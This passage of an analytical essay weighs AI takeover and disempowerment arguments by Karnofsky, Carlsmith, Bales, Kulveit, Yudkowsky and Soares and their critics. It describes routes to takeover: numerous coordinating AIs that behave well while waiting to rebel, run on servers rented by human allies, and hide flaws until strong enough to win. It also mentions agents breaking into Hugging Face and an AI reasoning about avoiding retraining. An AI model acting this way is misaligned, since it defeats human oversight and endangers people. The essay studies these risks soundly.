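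If several AIs did take control of the world together, none of them would be nearly omnipotent, though this would be little comfort to the people who had lost control. Each AI would have to bargain with the others and could get only what they accepted or couldn't stop.

A rival can restrain an AI only if it can survive an attack or retaliate strongly enough to deter one. In some fields, defence may be much harder than attack. An attacker needs to release an engineered virus only once, while the defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. In software, the balance depends largely on who has the better AI and who uses it first. If a small lead let one AI disable all its rivals before they could respond, those rivals would offer no protection.

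But easy attacks can also produce a stalemate. For most of the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could reliably stop the other's nuclear missiles, so neither could use its own to impose its will, because the other could still strike back. Such a strike could badly damage an AI that depended on data centres and power stations. To break the stalemate, the AI would have to disable every opponent's weapons at almost the same moment, or find somewhere safe to keep running afterwards.

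## How much of this would a catastrophe require?

An AI that could not survive a nuclear counterattack would not be nearly omnipotent, but it might still be able to kill a billion people. Refuting near-omnipotence therefore does not show that a superintelligence would be safe. It is also possible to accept that AI could do terrible damage, or even take over the world, without accepting that it almost certainly will.

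### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and asks how many copies its developer could run on the computing power that trained it. Based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for

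10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. The US armed forces, including reserves, have less than a hundredth as many people.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If the first human-level AI took only 10^26 operations to train, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies. But the developer could also use other chips, which is how Chan and colleagues arrive at millions of AI researchers for one company.

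Even 300 million copies might not be enough. The United States has slightly more people than that, plus factories and the world's most expensive armed forces, and it could not conquer everyone else. Karnofsky answers that the AI population would keep growing. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and make their own software more efficient, until there were billions of them.

The AIs would also need somewhere to run that people could not switch off, such as servers that human allies rented for them. Until then, they would mostly behave well while waiting for a chance to rebel. Meanwhile, people would put AIs in charge of more companies, robots and weapons because it was profitable.

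Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and that they coordinate with one another, and he leaves the reasons to other essays. The assumption about coordination matters a great deal because he says the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans, so any AIs that stayed loyal would count on our side. But if he is right about the rest, a takeover requires many AIs, secure computers and several years in which nobody stops their growth, and the AIs do not have to be smarter than humans.

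### From seeking power to taking it

One reason an AI might want to take over is that power is useful for almost any goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AIs that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. If such an AI had the wrong goals, it might work against anyone trying to correct it. Most dangerous technology doesn't resist correction, even when the harm it causes, such as radioactive contamination, is hard to clean up.

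Carlsmith divides the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability | Probability of this and all earlier claims |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AIs becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
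| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith called his overall estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. The difference between the fourth and fifth rows is more informative than the total. A reader who was sure that AI could never overpower humanity would set the fifth probability to zero, but would still face a 14% chance of a disaster costing over a trillion dollars.

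AIs could gain a great deal of power without people losing theirs. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power to do things from power over other people. A scientist who cures cancer may become rich and influential, but the patients gain too. The argument that power is useful for almost any goal concerns power to do things, so we need a further reason to expect AIs to harm people in acquiring or using it.

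Bales considers two reasons an AI might want power over people: to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. These reasons apply mainly to AIs of intermediate ability, because a weak AI could not control people, and an extremely strong one would have little use for their work and little to fear from them. Even an AI of intermediate ability might lose less by paying people than by fighting them, as countries often do with their neighbours.

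The other reason is that an AI might use up resources that people need, such as land and energy. Great ability makes this easier. But the danger comes mainly from AIs whose goals cover vast distances and long periods. An AI that only wants to give good advice on a stock trade in the next minute has little use for large amounts of land or energy.

People could also lose some kinds of power and keep others. In one of Bales's scenarios, AIs take over the rest of the Milky Way but leave us the Earth, perhaps because we still have weapons that could do them too much damage if they tried to conquer it. People might live well there but have no say in what happens in the rest of the galaxy. Bales concludes that the most radical losses of power require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

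### Power that people give away

People could lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because employers need their work.

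If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human managers would lose business to companies that did not. The winners could use some of their profits to lobby for weaker rules. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these pressures would reinforce one another, even if AI improved gradually and no AIs conspired.

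People might not notice for a long time that they were losing control of the economy, because they could be getting richer. Suppose AI-run businesses, mostly trading with one another, start as 1% of the economy and grow by 30% a year, while the part that people control grows by 3%. After 40 years people would be more than three times as rich, but they would control less than 1% of the economy. The AI businesses might then outbid them for land and energy, until many people could not afford necessities.

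Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people react to what they think is coming. Depositors who expect a bank to fail, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but people could still lose the conflict, since a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with AI.

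People might also hand over power deliberately. In November 2026 this became a public argument between AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense to let a car drive once statistics show that it drives more safely than you do. Mills also mentioned an old company slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

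Mills quoted Amodei's earlier remark that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

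Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He also accused rival executives of talking about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

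His distinction is clear for driving one car, but less so when an AI drafts all of a minister's options, predicts their effects and carries out the one the minister signs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then keep the formal right to decide without being able to use it well.

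Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, opposes handing control to AI but thinks much of the industry expects it. According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people in the industry think AI control is inevitable but don't necessarily think it is good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a conversation with one such person, who builds AI at a large company. He said he would prefer an outcome other than permanent rule by AI but could see no other option after superintelligence.

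A false belief in near-omnipotence could be dangerous in itself, because people who think resistance is pointless are less likely to resist. An AI that gains power because people don't resist doesn't need to hack or deceive anyone. The harm would depend partly on whether people can take the power back, which is much easier if they still run some of the factories, courts and power stations.

### Does near-certain extinction need a sudden jump?

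Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. In *More Was Possible*, Collier argues that this certainty depends on a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves steadily, researchers can study systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and learn from their failures. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier thinks this implies that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything useful about it.

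The book illustrates its case with a story in which developers leave an AI called Sable thinking for 16 hours overnight, and it works out how to get around the training meant to stop it from escaping. Like Collier, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that the book's confidence in its conclusion is justified. He considers the risk of an AI takeover high but thinks many smaller measures could each reduce it.

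Yudkowsky denies that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. On LessWrong, one defender of the book says that Sable differs from earlier AIs mainly in degree, and compares the technical advances behind it to those between recent generations of real models. The book mentions that AI models in 2024 had already reasoned about how to avoid retraining.

The defenders' better argument is that an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even when its ability rises smoothly. An AI that would lose a fight with humanity has a reason to cooperate, but a slightly stronger one may have a reason to attack. People would learn something from a weak AI's failed attempt to take over, but they would still have no experience with an AI that could succeed.

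Suppose an AI has a dangerous flaw, three weaker versions had the same flaw, and each had an independent 50% chance of revealing it. The chance that none did is only 12.5%. But if all the weaker versions hid the flaw until they were strong enough to win, testing 30 of them would reveal no more than testing three. Gradual progress therefore helps only if weaker AIs fail in ways that people can see. Some do, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but we don't know how many failures went unnoticed.

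The book's critics and defenders both concede a good deal. In a reply on LessWrong, Clara Collier withdrew her most extreme wording, which had tied the book's case to an intelligence explosion. She still thinks the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones, but she agrees that the chance of superintelligence killing everyone is unacceptably high. MacAskill gives a 10–20% chance to an intelligence explosion much larger than the one he expects. One defender agreed that the book does not show that extinction is certain. Another agreed that Sable's jump in ability breaks the tools for monitoring it, which a more gradual increase might not do.

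Collier also objects to defining superintelligence to include the ability to take over the world. She expects AIs across a wide range of ability to surpass human experts but be unable to defeat humanity alone, and thinks that what happens in that range depends on how people respond. Kraus similarly says that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs so powerful that there is no going back. But Kraus adds that it is far too early for sceptics to claim they have won the argument.

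The critics seem right to doubt that extinction is nearly certain. Without a sudden jump in capability, it would be nearly certain only if weaker AIs hid their flaws almost perfectly and every later defence also failed. A serious risk requires much less, and most people on both sides accept that the risk is serious.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends less on how intelligent AI becomes than on how much power people let it have. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools. They think people can stay in control of AI too, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

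dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, finds the centre of the disagreement in one of their diagrams. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable AI will be a more powerful one, and so they concentrate on not losing control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the step from capability to power as something that institutions and regulations can block. A bank, for example, could let an AI recommend loans without letting it move any money. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that disputes their view, notes that they expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

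Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions look reasonable so far. AI has only matched the best forecasters, and nobody has shown that it can reliably sway people who are on guard.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that such limits will not last. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and to emerge so capable that any claim about what AI "can't possibly do" becomes irrelevant. This reply depends on fast self-improvement and large headroom, so it will not convince anyone who doubts either.

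A more modest reply is that the barrier between capability and power is unreliable. OpenAI did not give its agents access to Hugging Face's systems, but they broke in anyway. People also have commercial reasons to remove the barrier. If one bank makes its AI wait for a human to approve each payment and another doesn't, customers may prefer the faster bank. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that people could keep control of AI, but a weaker case that they will.

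### What each conclusion requires

Of the conclusions in the table, mass harm requires the least. An AI that helped to release an engineered virus would need one dangerous skill and a gap in the world's defences, and it would not have to survive or gain anything. Besides ability, every conclusion in the table also requires that the AI has bad goals, that somebody misuses it, or that competition pushes people to give it too much power.

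| Conclusion | Premises it needs | Strength required |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | Any one of persuasion, control of computers or physical production | Expert ability in one dangerous field, where defences are weak |
| Loss of human control, if AIs seize it | Control of computers, physical production and victory over rivals, with enough persuasion to recruit helpers | Human-level ability could be enough if the AIs are numerous, coordinate and have years to grow |
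| Loss of human control, if people give it away | None of the seven in full | AI does most work better and more cheaply, and people cannot or will not take control back |
| Near-certain extinction on the first failure | Headroom, physical production and victory over rivals, plus either fast self-improvement or nearly perfect concealment | Far above human level, and reliable enough to win at the first attempt |
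| Arbitrary reshaping of the world | Nearly all seven | Close to the limits of physics for almost any goal, soon and despite opposition |
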